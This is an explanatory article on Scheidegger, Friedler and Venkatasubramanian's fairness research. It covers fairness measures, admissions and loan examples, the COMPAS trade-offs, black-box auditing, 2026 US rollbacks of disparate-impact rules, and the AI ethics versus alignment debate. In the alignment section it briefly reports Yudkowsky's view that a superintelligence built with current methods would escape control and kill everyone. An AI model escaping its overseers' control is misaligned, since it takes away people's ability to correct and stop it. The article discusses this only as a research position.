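# Carlos Scheidegger's fairness research and what it implies for accountable machine learning and AI oversight

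## The researchers, their field and the dispute between AI ethics and AI alignment

Carlos Scheidegger is a Brazilian-born computer scientist who co-wrote a series of papers on fairness in machine learning between 2014 and the early 2020s. In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from past examples instead of a person writing it by hand. In *The (Im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2021) listed criminal sentences, hiring choices and loan applications among the decisions that such systems commonly determine, and warned that the systems can discriminate against people by their demographic characteristics.

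Scheidegger's main co-authors were Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who later directed the Center for Tech Responsibility at Brown University. With a changing group of students, they studied how to choose a measure of fairness, how an outsider can examine a model whose workings are hidden, and how police software can go wrong when it learns from records that its own patrol orders helped to create. This work bears on what information and access people need to hold the makers of automated systems to account. The field is usually called AI ethics. Researchers in a neighbouring field, AI alignment, try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and members of the two fields have argued publicly over whether they compete or share problems.

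### Scheidegger and his co-authors

Scheidegger started in data visualisation. He worked at AT&T Research in New York before moving to the University of Arizona, where he was an associate professor by 2020. In the University of Arizona's *Faculty Spotlight* (2020), he said he had "stumbled into" each of his research areas. His fairness work began when he ran into a former professor at a conference and asked to come along to lunch. Their conversation led to what he called one of the early papers in the field.

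He has since left university research. In *Quarto*, a set of slides for a talk, Scheidegger (2024) introduced himself as a "recovering academic" who had joined the software company Posit three years earlier and was now lead programmer of Quarto, an open-source system for writing scientific and technical documents. He called himself the project's lead engineer in a question session that Posit (2025) published. In April 2026, in *What's next*, Scheidegger (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the software.

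The joint papers listed in Friedler's curriculum vitae (2025) run from 2014 to 2023. In December 2014 Michael Feldman, Friedler, John Moeller, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian presented a way to detect and remove unequal outcomes between groups. An essay on conflicting definitions of fairness and a method for auditing models from outside followed in 2016. A mathematical model of predictive policing, developed with Danielle Ensign and Scott Neville, appeared in 2018. In 2019 the group compared methods for making classifiers fairer and studied stereotyping in data. Two papers from 2020 and 2021 criticised Shapley values, a popular technique that explains a model's output by dividing the credit for it among the inputs. The last listed paper with Scheidegger's name, from 2023, is about unequal access to information in social networks.

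Friedler notes that the author orderings on these papers are mostly alphabetical, or put students first and faculty last, so they don't show how much Scheidegger or anyone else contributed. The researchers' careers differ more clearly. Friedler trained in geometric algorithms, spent two years at Google, and also works on machine learning for discovering new materials. She and Venkatasubramanian later moved into government and policy, and Scheidegger moved into software.

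### The basic terms, in one loan decision

Suppose a bank wants software that sorts loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse. It gathers its records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and whether they repaid, which serve as the training data. A learning program uses these data to derive a classifier, a rule that puts each new application into one of the two classes.

The law restricts unequal treatment by race or sex, and people who share such a trait form a protected group. Suppose 90% of the bank's past borrowers in group A repaid, and 80% in group B. These figures are the base rates, the share of each group recorded in the bank's data as having the outcome it is trying to predict. The data cover only people the bank lent to, so it doesn't know how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

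Now the classifier approves 50 of every 100 applicants from group A and 35 of every 100 from group B. These shares, 50% and 35%, are the selection rates. A US rule of thumb, the 80% rule, divides the lower by the higher:

35% ÷ 50% = 0.70

The result is below 0.80, so the rule flags the bank's process. With 40 approvals in group B, the process would just pass. US agencies wrote the rule for hiring, but this example applies it to loans. A flag is a reason to look more closely at the process. The calculation does not use base rates, so a flag does not show whether the gap comes from real differences in ability to repay, faulty records, or something else that the bank ought to fix.

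A regulator might be able to submit test applications to a classifier and see its answers without seeing the rule it uses. To that regulator, the classifier is a black-box model.

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values their designers or society intend. Even the loan classifier can be misaligned, because its designers built it to predict recorded repayment, while the bank or the public may want sound lending to anyone who can afford the debt. Alignment researchers mostly have far more capable systems in mind, but those systems can have the same gap between the goal specified and the goal intended.

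### From a workshop to a conference

The December 2014 paper was first presented at FAT/ML, a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Friedler co-chaired the workshop's programme in 2015 and 2016. By January 2018, when FAccT issued the press release for its first full conference, the workshop had been running for more than four years, and there were similar meetings on recommender systems and language processing. The organisers called the conference FAT* and held it at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, with 17 peer-reviewed papers and an expected audience of more than 450. They wanted lawyers, social scientists and policymakers to attend as well as programmers.

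The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing, in 2019 and took its current name, FAccT, in January 2020. The by-laws of FAccT (2023) give the date of the name change as 25 January, two days before that year's meeting opened in Barcelona, but the conference's website places it just after the meeting.

Friedler co-founded the conference, co-chaired its 2018 programme, and sat on its executive committee from 2018 to 2020 and again from 2025. She and Christo Wilson are listed on dblp as the editors of the 2018 proceedings. Venkatasubramanian was one of two press contacts for the first conference. Scheidegger contributed research, and three of his papers with Friedler appeared at the conference, in 2018, 2019 and 2023. The journal version of their auditing paper won a best-paper award from *Knowledge and Information Systems* in 2021.

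Committee seats are evidence that colleagues trust a researcher, but they don't show whether a result is right. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) is a better guide to how central the group's subject became. It sorted all 224 papers and abstracts in the proceedings from 2018 to 2021, by hand and by computer, and found that fairness and machine learning were the most prominent topics and that accountability became more prominent over time. The group was therefore working on the conference's main topics, though a count of topics cannot show how much any one paper influenced the rest.

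### The White House and the Blueprint

From July 2021 to December 2022, Friedler was Assistant Director for Data and Democracy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the US president. Her work there included the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, according to her Data & Society profile page, *Sorelle Friedler*. Venkatasubramanian advised the White House on the same document. By then, Scheidegger was at Posit.

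The office published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022. It lists protections people should have when automated systems affect their lives, including protection from algorithmic discrimination, notice that a system is in use, and a human alternative where appropriate. Several of these are close to the group's research topics. The Blueprint had no legal force. *AI harms are already here*, an April 2023 essay from the New York research institute Data & Society, recommended it as a starting point for regulation but said its value depended on whether it was enacted and actually enforced.

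By September 2025, after the change of administration, Friedler's link to the Blueprint led to the archived website of the Biden White House. She had also spoken on the subject at an informational hearing of a California Assembly committee in February 2024 and given a closed briefing to the AI task force of the US House of Representatives that June. In August 2025 she became chair of the Association for Computing Machinery's US policy committee.

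### Do present harms and alignment compete?

The disagreement between the two fields reached a wide audience in 2023. That spring, an open letter called for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Leading researchers and company heads then raised the possibility of human extinction from AI in a short statement. In June, a third text, from FAccT, focused on harms AI systems were already causing, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

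*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, issued through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), responded sharply to the pause letter. Its writers had earlier criticized large language models in *Stochastic Parrots*. The statement says that the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. This argument concerns responsibility as well as timing. If the public comes to think of the danger as a future machine that escapes its makers' control, people will more easily overlook the company that deploys a faulty system today, and accountability requires someone to answer for the harm.

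A second argument on this side is that talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to improbable catastrophes leaves less for people whom existing systems already hurt, many of them from marginalised communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. It assumes that the catastrophes are improbable and that one kind of work takes resources from the other, and alignment researchers reject both premises.

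Roytburg and Miller trace the case for alignment to the stakes described by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom, a philosopher, holds that the possible outcomes of building a superintelligence range so widely, from benevolent to catastrophic, that the research has to come first. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. A bank that finds its classifier unfair can withdraw it and compensate people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think nobody can count on such a second attempt with a system much more capable than its overseers, and that even good work on today's classifiers may address the wrong problem.

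Defenders of alignment also complain that calls for justice or inclusivity in ethics research often lack the technical detail an engineer could act on. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It is weak against Scheidegger's group, whose members turned a legal rule of thumb into a mathematical test, built a procedure for auditing models and wrote equations for a policing system. It is harder to determine whether those formal versions capture what people mean by fairness.

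The FAccT statement is less partisan than its place in the dispute suggests. It addressed harms from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability" and urged policymakers to use the tools researchers already had for designing, auditing or resisting such systems. More than 250 people signed it, including Friedler and Venkatasubramanian and the alignment researchers David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Signing a short text reveals little about a person's view of alignment as a whole, but the list of names is evidence against two closed camps. Scheidegger is not on the list, and he appears to have made no public statement on alignment or large language models.

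Others said outright that the choice was false. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office and signed the FAccT statement, shared an expert group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention. At the same 2023 conference, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) brought a concern familiar from safety research, about systems that act with growing independence, to an audience used to discussing fairness.

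### How far apart the two fields are

Two studies have tried to measure the distance between AI ethics and AI alignment. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with AI ethics or with AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. They used keywords to sort papers and authors into the two camps and excluded authors with only one paper. Of the collaborations they counted, 83.1% were between two people from the same camp, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between camps.

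The 83.1% probably makes the gap look wider than it is. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had used keywords from both lists. The study's separate percentages for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) combine to give exactly 83.1% if one leaves out these mixed authors, so the figure seems to describe only authors who used keywords from one list. The conference sample also excludes preprints, where a good deal of safety research first appears.

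Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 3,555 papers, about half from each field. A language model scored how directly each paper took up the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. From the scores they sorted papers into four modes of engagement:

| Mode | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No substantive discussion of the other field | 95.4% of the total |
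| Compartmentalised coexistence | The two agendas side by side, with little contact | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Joint work on a problem, with the disagreements stated | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | An attempt to discredit the other side | 32 |

Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%), and safety papers were more likely to build bridges (2.14% against 1.19%). The counts are small, and the classification is not very reliable. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their initial agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found them persuasive, so the second pair of figures is a poor independent check.

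The 95.4% figure is good evidence that the fields rarely discuss each other, but weak evidence that they are hostile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, yet a paper counts as disengaged if it scores low. Someone who writes about bias in medical images may have had no reason to mention superintelligence.

Neither study settles whether the fields compete for funding, posts and political attention, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave funding out of their analysis. There is much better evidence that the fields share problems, though they could do so and still compete for the same grants. Researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can interpret, benchmarks that do not measure what their makers believe they measure, and weak governance. Both also study how to learn what people value and build it into a system. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see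 the most room for joint work on what an evaluation can and cannot establish about an AI system.

So far the contact between the two fields has mostly been over values and governance. Among papers that engage with the other field or combine its ideas with their own, between 42% and 50% discuss discrimination and related harms as a risk, compared with 35% of the disengaged papers. But 18% to 25% offer methods for measuring or reducing unfair outcomes, compared with 30% of the disengaged papers. The individual differences are not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but methods for examining opaque models are also less common in the papers that engage or combine ideas. Scheidegger and his co-authors spent most of a decade building these kinds of tools.

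## Choosing a fairness measure for college admissions

A college that wants to admit students with potential can't measure potential directly. Nor can it directly measure grit, the ability to keep working with passion towards a chosen goal, which it may believe helps students succeed. It has only survey answers, test scores and school grades. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) built a theory of fairness around this gap between what a decision-maker wants to know and what it can measure, using college admissions as their running example. They argued that competing measures of fairness rest on different assumptions about the gap, and that anyone who picks a measure adopts its assumptions, usually without stating them.

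### What the college wants and what it has

The construct space contains the qualities on which the college means to base its decision. The observed space contains the measurements that stand in for them. The 2016 preprint has one construct space, one observed space and one space of decisions. In their 2021 article the three researchers split the decisions as well, because the outcome a college hopes to predict can be as hard to observe as grit:

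| | Construct space | Observed space |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Grit, intelligence | Survey answers, test results, essays |
| Decisions | How well the student will do in college | Grade average after the first year |

Each space has its own measure of distance. Two applicants are close in the construct space if they are alike in the qualities that matter for admission, and close in the observed space if their files look alike. Individual fairness means that applicants with similar qualities receive similar decisions. Non-discrimination means that groups with similar qualities, each taken as a whole, receive similar decisions. The college cannot check either condition directly because it sees only the files.

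Every measurement contains some noise, which may make all applicants' scores a little unreliable. Structural bias, by contrast, shifts the measurements of whole groups relative to one another. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, a US admissions test, worked differently for African American students. If so, the scores are a doubtful guide to those students' ability.

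The college therefore has to make an assumption about the qualities it cannot observe. Under "what you see is what you get", it assumes that the application files reflect the real differences between applicants. Under "we're all equal", it assumes that the groups do not differ in these qualities, or it decides to treat them as if they did not, perhaps because any difference comes from the schools the applicants had to attend. The mathematics is the same whether the college believes the groups are equal or chooses to treat them that way.

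A college's aims do not always determine which worldview it should adopt. A college that wants students who are already accomplished could adopt either one, depending on whether it trusts the exams, and so could a college looking for innate potential. But a college that wants admissions to even out the advantages of class has chosen "we're all equal" as a policy.

### What the theorems prove

Theorem 4.1 of the preprint shows that a college that trusts its files can be fair to individuals by treating similar files similarly. The proof adds up the errors from measurement and scoring. Suppose two applicants' real qualities differ by 0.05 on some scale. If measurement changes the distance between any two people by at most 0.01, their files differ by at most 0.06. If the scoring rule changes distances by at most 0.02, their scores differ by at most 0.08.

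Theorem 4.3 covers a college that assumes the groups are equal. If groups are almost alike in the construct space and receive almost the same decisions, the process has treated them almost alike, so it doesn't discriminate. The preprint measures discrimination by group skew, which is the distortion between groups divided by the distortion within them. If the groups differ by at most ε in their qualities and ε′ in their decisions, the skew is at most:

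max(ε, ε′) ÷ δ

Here δ is a small amount of random noise that keeps the divisor above zero, so the bound is useful only if the groups differ by much less than the noise. The theorem needs no assumption about how tests distort ability, so it appeals to people who distrust tests. But its conclusion is close to its premise, and it protects only groups, not individuals. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) describes a classifier that selects half of each group but is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other.

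Theorem 4.2, a negative result, concerns all-or-nothing decisions and applies even when the files are accurate. If a college accepts some applicants and rejects the rest, two nearly identical applicants will get opposite decisions. The proof assumes that applicants are packed closely enough for such a pair to exist. A numerical score avoids this abrupt difference until the college turns scores into offers.

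The preprint's more striking claim is that structural bias rules out any guarantee of individual fairness. This is presented in the introduction as an impossibility result, but the argument is in prose, with no numbered theorem. If tests give two equally able applicants scores that differ by an unknown amount of bias, a rule based only on their files cannot reliably treat them alike. This is a good argument against a guarantee, but it doesn't show that every decision made from biased data is unfair. A college that knew the size of the bias could correct for it.

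Friedler and colleagues make a similar argument about groups. Suppose one group really is stronger, and biased tests exaggerate its lead. Treating applicants with similar files alike then gives that group more places than its lead justifies. Equalising the groups' outcomes gives it too few, so equalising can also be discriminatory, unless the groups really are equal or the college has decided to treat them as equal.

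### Two hundred applicants

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. Past records suggest that 60 of the applicants in group A would succeed in college, and 40 in group B. In both groups, a classifier accepts 80% of those who would succeed and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed, according to the records | 60 | 40 |
| Accepted and would succeed | 48 | 32 |
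| Accepted and would not succeed | 8 | 12 |
| Total accepted | 56 | 44 |
| Share of those accepted who succeed | 86% | 73% |

The ratio of the selection rates is 44 ÷ 56 = 0.79, so the classifier narrowly fails the 80% rule. It would pass with one more acceptance in group B.

Someone who believes that "what you see is what you get" will find little wrong with this classifier. It makes each kind of error equally often in both groups, and the 12-point gap in selection rates is smaller than the 20-point gap in recorded success. They might even object that it favors group B, whose accepted applicants are less likely to succeed.

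Someone who believes that "we're all equal" will blame the records. Suppose 60 applicants in each group would really succeed, but the college counts only people who graduate within six years, and 20 of the able applicants in group B would take longer. The classifier treats these 20 like the applicants who would fail, and accepts 4 of them. It therefore accepts 36 of the 60 able applicants in group B, or 60%, compared with 80% in group A, even though the error rates calculated from the records are equal. On this view, the college should accept the same share of each group.

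Equal base rates remove the conflict. If each group had 50 likely successes in the records, the same classifier would accept 50 people from each, and 80% of them would succeed. The two groups would have the same selection, error and success rates.

### COMPAS and the incompatibility theorems

The same conflict became public in May 2016 over COMPAS, a program that scored US defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to commit another crime. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) recounts the dispute. The news organisation ProPublica examined data from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants with no later arrest, Black defendants had higher scores than white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score predicted about the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed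 about the right measure of bias much more than about the data.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. They considered three conditions:

- People who go on to reoffend have similar scores in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have similar scores in both groups.
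- A predicted risk of, say, 15% means that about 15% of those people reoffend, whichever group they belong to.

All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal. They can hold approximately only if the predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a parallel result for yes-or-no predictions, which one equation captures:

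FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the admissions example, p is a group's base rate. FPR, the false positive rate, is the college's acceptance rate among applicants who would fail. FNR, the false negative rate, is its rejection rate among applicants who would succeed. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of accepted applicants who succeed. The right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 for group A and 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.8 for group B. Both come to 0.20.

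Now suppose the college also insists on an 86% success rate in group B, while still accepting 80% of its able applicants. By the equation, group B's false positive rate must then be about 9%. An applicant from group A who would fail is now more than twice as likely to be admitted as one from group B who would fail. No algorithm can avoid this, because the equation follows from the definitions of the four quantities.

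Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian wrote in a 2021 article that the impossibility holds only for someone who trusts the recorded outcomes. Strictly, the equation holds for any set of records, and a person's worldview determines whether error rates calculated from those records are worth equalising. The COMPAS data record arrests, but the police miss some crimes and arrest some innocent people. Equal error rates should give little reassurance to anyone who thinks the police also arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct.

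### How many choices there are in practice

By 2018 one tutorial had counted 21 measures of fairness. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) tested how much such measures and the methods built around them differ in practice. They used five datasets: promotion exams taken by 118 firefighters, US census incomes, German credit records and two versions of ProPublica's COMPAS data. They ran ordinary classifiers and four methods for making classifiers fairer on ten random splits of each dataset, training on two-thirds of the records and testing on the rest.

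Many of the measures correlated strongly, and they formed two main clusters. The measures in one cluster compare selection rates and include the ratio behind the 80% rule. Most of those in the other compare accuracy and error rates. The published correlations cover only two pairings of a dataset with an algorithm, so the pattern may not be general. Still, the clusters roughly match the two worldviews, since selection rates matter most to people who distrust the records and error rates to people who trust them. The college's choice between the clusters probably matters more than its choice of measures within one.

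None of the methods was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. The results also changed with how the data was split into training and test sets. On the census data, one method seemed to offer the best balance between accuracy and equal treatment of men and women, but its fairness varied so much between splits that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a poor choice. They recommended that researchers report results over several splits. If a college tests its classifier on only one split, the classifier could pass or fail the 80% rule by luck, especially when one acceptance can decide the result.

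Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, doubt that the incompatibility theorems matter much in practice, because few people need exact equality. They calculated that if a college tolerates a difference of 5 percentage points on each measure, and base rates differ by less than 20 points, many combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value are possible. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) uses this finding to argue that inconsistent measures need not delay building responsible AI systems.

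Their experiments on five datasets mostly support the calculation. In data from a German-language exam in Ukraine, the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, and no selection met all the conditions. Combining traits such as race and sex usually widens the gaps in base rates, which leaves fewer selections that meet the conditions. The experiments often found a fair selection, but they used outcomes that were already known, so a classifier working from application files might not find one.

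All three measures rely on the recorded outcomes. Suppose the college improves its classifier so that it accepts 5% of the applicants who would fail, down from 20%. It now accepts 50 people from group A, of whom 96% succeed, and 35 from group B, of whom 91% succeed. The classifier meets all three conditions to within 5 points, which almost ends the kind of dispute that ProPublica had with Northpointe. But the ratio of selection rates has fallen from 0.79 to 0.70, which makes the dispute between the two worldviews worse.

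### Whether evidence can settle the choice

If the two worldviews were only beliefs about facts, research might decide between them. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use social scientists' tests of whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. One of their examples is software that picked US patients for extra medical care. Its makers wanted to find those with the greatest needs, but used the cost of care as a stand-in. Earlier researchers had found that only 18% of the patients one such program picked were Black, and that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Patients with less access to care had cost less than others with the same needs.

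Jacobs and Wallach don't discuss worldviews, but this example suggests that evidence can count heavily against a worldview. After such a finding, it is hard to defend the "what you see is what you get" view of medical costs. A college could similarly check whether students with the same test score do equally well later, whichever group they come from, and whether the scores agree with other measures of ability. The second check is useful only if the other measures don't share the test's flaws. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but this would reveal little about crime.

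A factual check could not refute a college that treats groups as equal as a matter of policy, or tell it whether to equalise error rates or the success rates of those it accepts. Jacobs and Wallach regard that second question as a dispute about values, and object that mathematical language puts it out of reach of the people it affects. Values therefore cannot be removed from the choice of measure, but some of what looks like a clash of values is a factual question that nobody has checked.

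The college can also take a position between the two worldviews. Yeom and Tschantz use α for the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. It is 0 if "we're all equal" and 1 if "what you see is what you get". A classifier passes their test if the gap in selection rates is no larger than α times the recorded gap. In the example with 56 and 44 acceptances, this means:

12 ≤ α × 20, so α ≥ 0.6

A college that thinks at least 60% of the recorded gap is real can keep its classifier, even though it fails the 80% rule. The test only limits the gap, so the college still has to check whether it is accepting the right people.

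Yeom and Tschantz want social research and public debate to determine α, and a mistake in either direction has consequences. If the whole 20-point gap is real and the college equalises selection rates anyway, its average accuracy across the two groups cannot exceed 90%. If the college sets α too high, it may give group A a larger advantage than the real difference justifies. Research can narrow the range of α, but the college still has to decide which mistake it would rather risk.

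### The same choice in language models

A college that used a large language model to read application essays would face the same choice with a tool not built for admissions. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) review the standard definitions of fairness and argue that no general-purpose model can be fair across all its uses. Developers can't remove every sign of sex or origin, because ordinary text is full of clues and models readily infer such traits from a person's writing. Measures that compare groups need a defined population, which a huge collection of text does not provide. The right treatment also depends on the task, since a lender may have to ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor often needs to know a patient's.

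This is a weaker kind of impossibility than the one Kleinberg and colleagues proved. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically, and that new definitions of fairness might get round it. They also write that the older measures conflict in real settings "even to an approximation", which is hard to reconcile with the results of Bell and colleagues. Anthis and colleagues advise evaluating models in particular contexts, and there the older methods still work. A college can count how many applicants from each group its essay-reading model would accept, and it may well get 56 and 44 again.

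The model's developer has to choose earlier, during training. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Anthis and colleagues point out that the comparisons inevitably come from particular people. They ask whose values the language model should follow, which of those people's values, and from what point in time, since values change.

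In the terms of the admissions framework, the ratings are in the observed space and what people value is in the construct space. A developer who takes the ratings as given has in effect assumed that "what you see is what you get". Suppose 80 of 100 raters come from one country and 20 from another, and the two groups disagree about how blunt an answer should be. Counting every rating equally will usually favor the first country's taste, while counting each country equally produces a near tie that the developer has to break. More ratings from the same people would make either result more precise without showing which weighting is right.

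Some developers have another language model do part of the judging, because people cannot check as many answers as these systems produce. Anthis and colleagues see promise in this, but warn that the judging model may add its own biases. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's tests to such judges, including whether their scores agree with other measures of the same quality and whether they predict other things that should follow from that quality. Agreement with human raters is weak evidence that the scores are valid if the judge learned from the preferences of similar people, just as agreement between two scores based on arrests is weak evidence about crime.

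## Auditing a model from the outside

A lender can leave race out of its model and still turn applicants away by race. If most Black residents of a city live in a few postcodes, a model that marks those postcodes down will refuse many of them. The postcode is then a proxy, a feature that carries information about another feature. Lenders did the same by hand, a practice known as redlining. Deleting the postcode is a crude remedy, because it may also carry useful information about house prices, and other features may still reveal race. The lender may also refuse to show outsiders how its model works. Scheidegger and his co-authors approached the problem first through the data and later through the model's outputs.

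### Testing the data without the model

Their first method is based on the legal idea of disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral process has widely different outcomes for different groups. The idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court stopped a company from selecting workers by intelligence tests and high school diplomas, both strongly correlated with race. The Court held that intent did not matter, but that an employer could defend a practice its business needed.

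*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposed a test that needs only the data. If nobody can predict race from the other features, no model that uses those features can discriminate by race, because discriminatory decisions would themselves help someone predict race. In the earlier loan example, the lender approved 50% of group A and 35% of group B. Someone who sees only the decisions can guess that approved applicants belong to A and refused ones to B. The guess is wrong for the 50% of A whom the lender refused and the 35% of B whom it approved. The average of the two, 42.5%, is the balanced error rate. It gives each group equal weight whatever its size, so guessing at random scores 50%, as does always naming the larger group.

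The test compares the lowest balanced error rate that any predictor of race can reach with a threshold:

1/2 − β/8

Here β is the selection rate of the minority group. If β is 0.40, the threshold is 0.45. To fail the 80% rule, the lender would have to approve at least 50% of the majority. Guessing race from its decisions would then be wrong for 40% of the minority and at most 50% of the majority, so the average error across the two groups would be at most 45%. If the best predictor of race has an average error above 45%, a model that approves 40% of the minority can't fail the rule.

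The test provides little information when β is small. Suppose a lender approves 2% of the minority and 10% of the majority, a ratio of 0.2. Guessing race from these decisions still gives an error rate of 46%, because the lender refuses nearly everyone. The threshold at β = 0.02 is 49.75%, which an auditor could hardly distinguish from chance in a sample of ordinary size. Feldman and colleagues pointed out that an employer could exploit this weakness by interviewing many minority applicants whom it does not hire, which lowers β.

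"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" also describes a passing dataset as safe for any classifier, which is too broad. A pass covers only classifiers that select at least the share β of the minority used in the calculation. If the best predictor of race has an error rate of 46%, the data pass at β = 0.40. But a stricter lender could use the same data to approve 10% of the minority and 18% of the majority, a ratio of 0.56.

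In practice the auditor must also rely on the best predictor available, and a weak one may miss a proxy. Feldman and colleagues got encouraging results when they ran three ordinary classifiers on the firefighter, German credit and census data. Nearly all the data that passed the test gave ratios above 0.80, and the few exceptions were very close to that threshold.

### Disparate impact loses federal support

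US regulators give a failed test much less weight than they did when the paper appeared. An executive order of April 2025 turned federal policy against disparate-impact liability, and several agencies changed their rules in 2026.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made the change that matters most to the lender on 22 April 2026, when it amended its rule on equal access to credit. It removed the "effects test" and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The new rule took effect on 21 July, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC).

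Other agencies did the same. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that the department would no longer treat unintended harm to one group of students as discrimination. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims by August. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department.

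On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the government's hiring guidelines unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reported that the office would limit liability to practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Feldman and colleagues' approach, which ignores intent, is close to the opposite. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has since moved to withdraw its decades-old guidelines, the source of the 80% rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

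Agencies cannot repeal a statute, and Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act's own provisions on disparate impact still protect workers from unfair AI hiring tools. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the credit rule on 29 October, and NCLC lists another case in Washington.

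### The 2016 audit, step by step

A test of the data can show that a lender could discriminate by race, but not that its model does. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, therefore tested the model itself. Their auditor never sees inside it, but needs to run it on chosen inputs and needs a dataset that records race and the true outcomes. An audit for race has three steps:

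1. The auditor runs the model on the original data and measures its accuracy.
2. The auditor changes every other feature just enough that it no longer reveals race.
3. The auditor runs the same model, without retraining it, on the changed data. The loss of accuracy is the indirect influence of race.

Suppose 60% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of a city. In the second step, the auditor reassigns postcodes until 40% of each group appears to live there. The auditor also adjusts incomes but keeps their order within each group. If the middle applicant earns $50,000 in group A and $40,000 in group B, the data now lists both at $45,000. Replacing incomes with random numbers would also hide race, but it would destroy the information about who can afford a loan.

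Adler and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data where they knew the right answer. Feature A was a row number that determined the correct class, B was twice A, and C was minus A. A decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of questions, learned to ask one question about A and ignored everything else. They compared their results with an audit of direct influence by Henelius and colleagues, which scrambles features without adjusting their proxies:

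| Feature | Direct influence | Indirect influence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B (twice A) | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| C (minus A) | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Random number | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Constant | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A score of 1.0 means that the tree still got every case right, so the feature had no influence. A score of 0.50 is no better than chance. Scrambling B doesn't change the score, because the tree doesn't use B. Adler and colleagues' method also changes A when it audits B, since A reveals B, and the tree's accuracy then falls. If A were a postcode and B were race, only their method would detect the indirect influence of race.

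The score of 0.53 shows how far the tree's accuracy depends on information that B shares with other features. Changing B alone would not change any decision. A lender could reply that its postcodes predict repayment for reasons unrelated to race, and the audit cannot show whether that is true.

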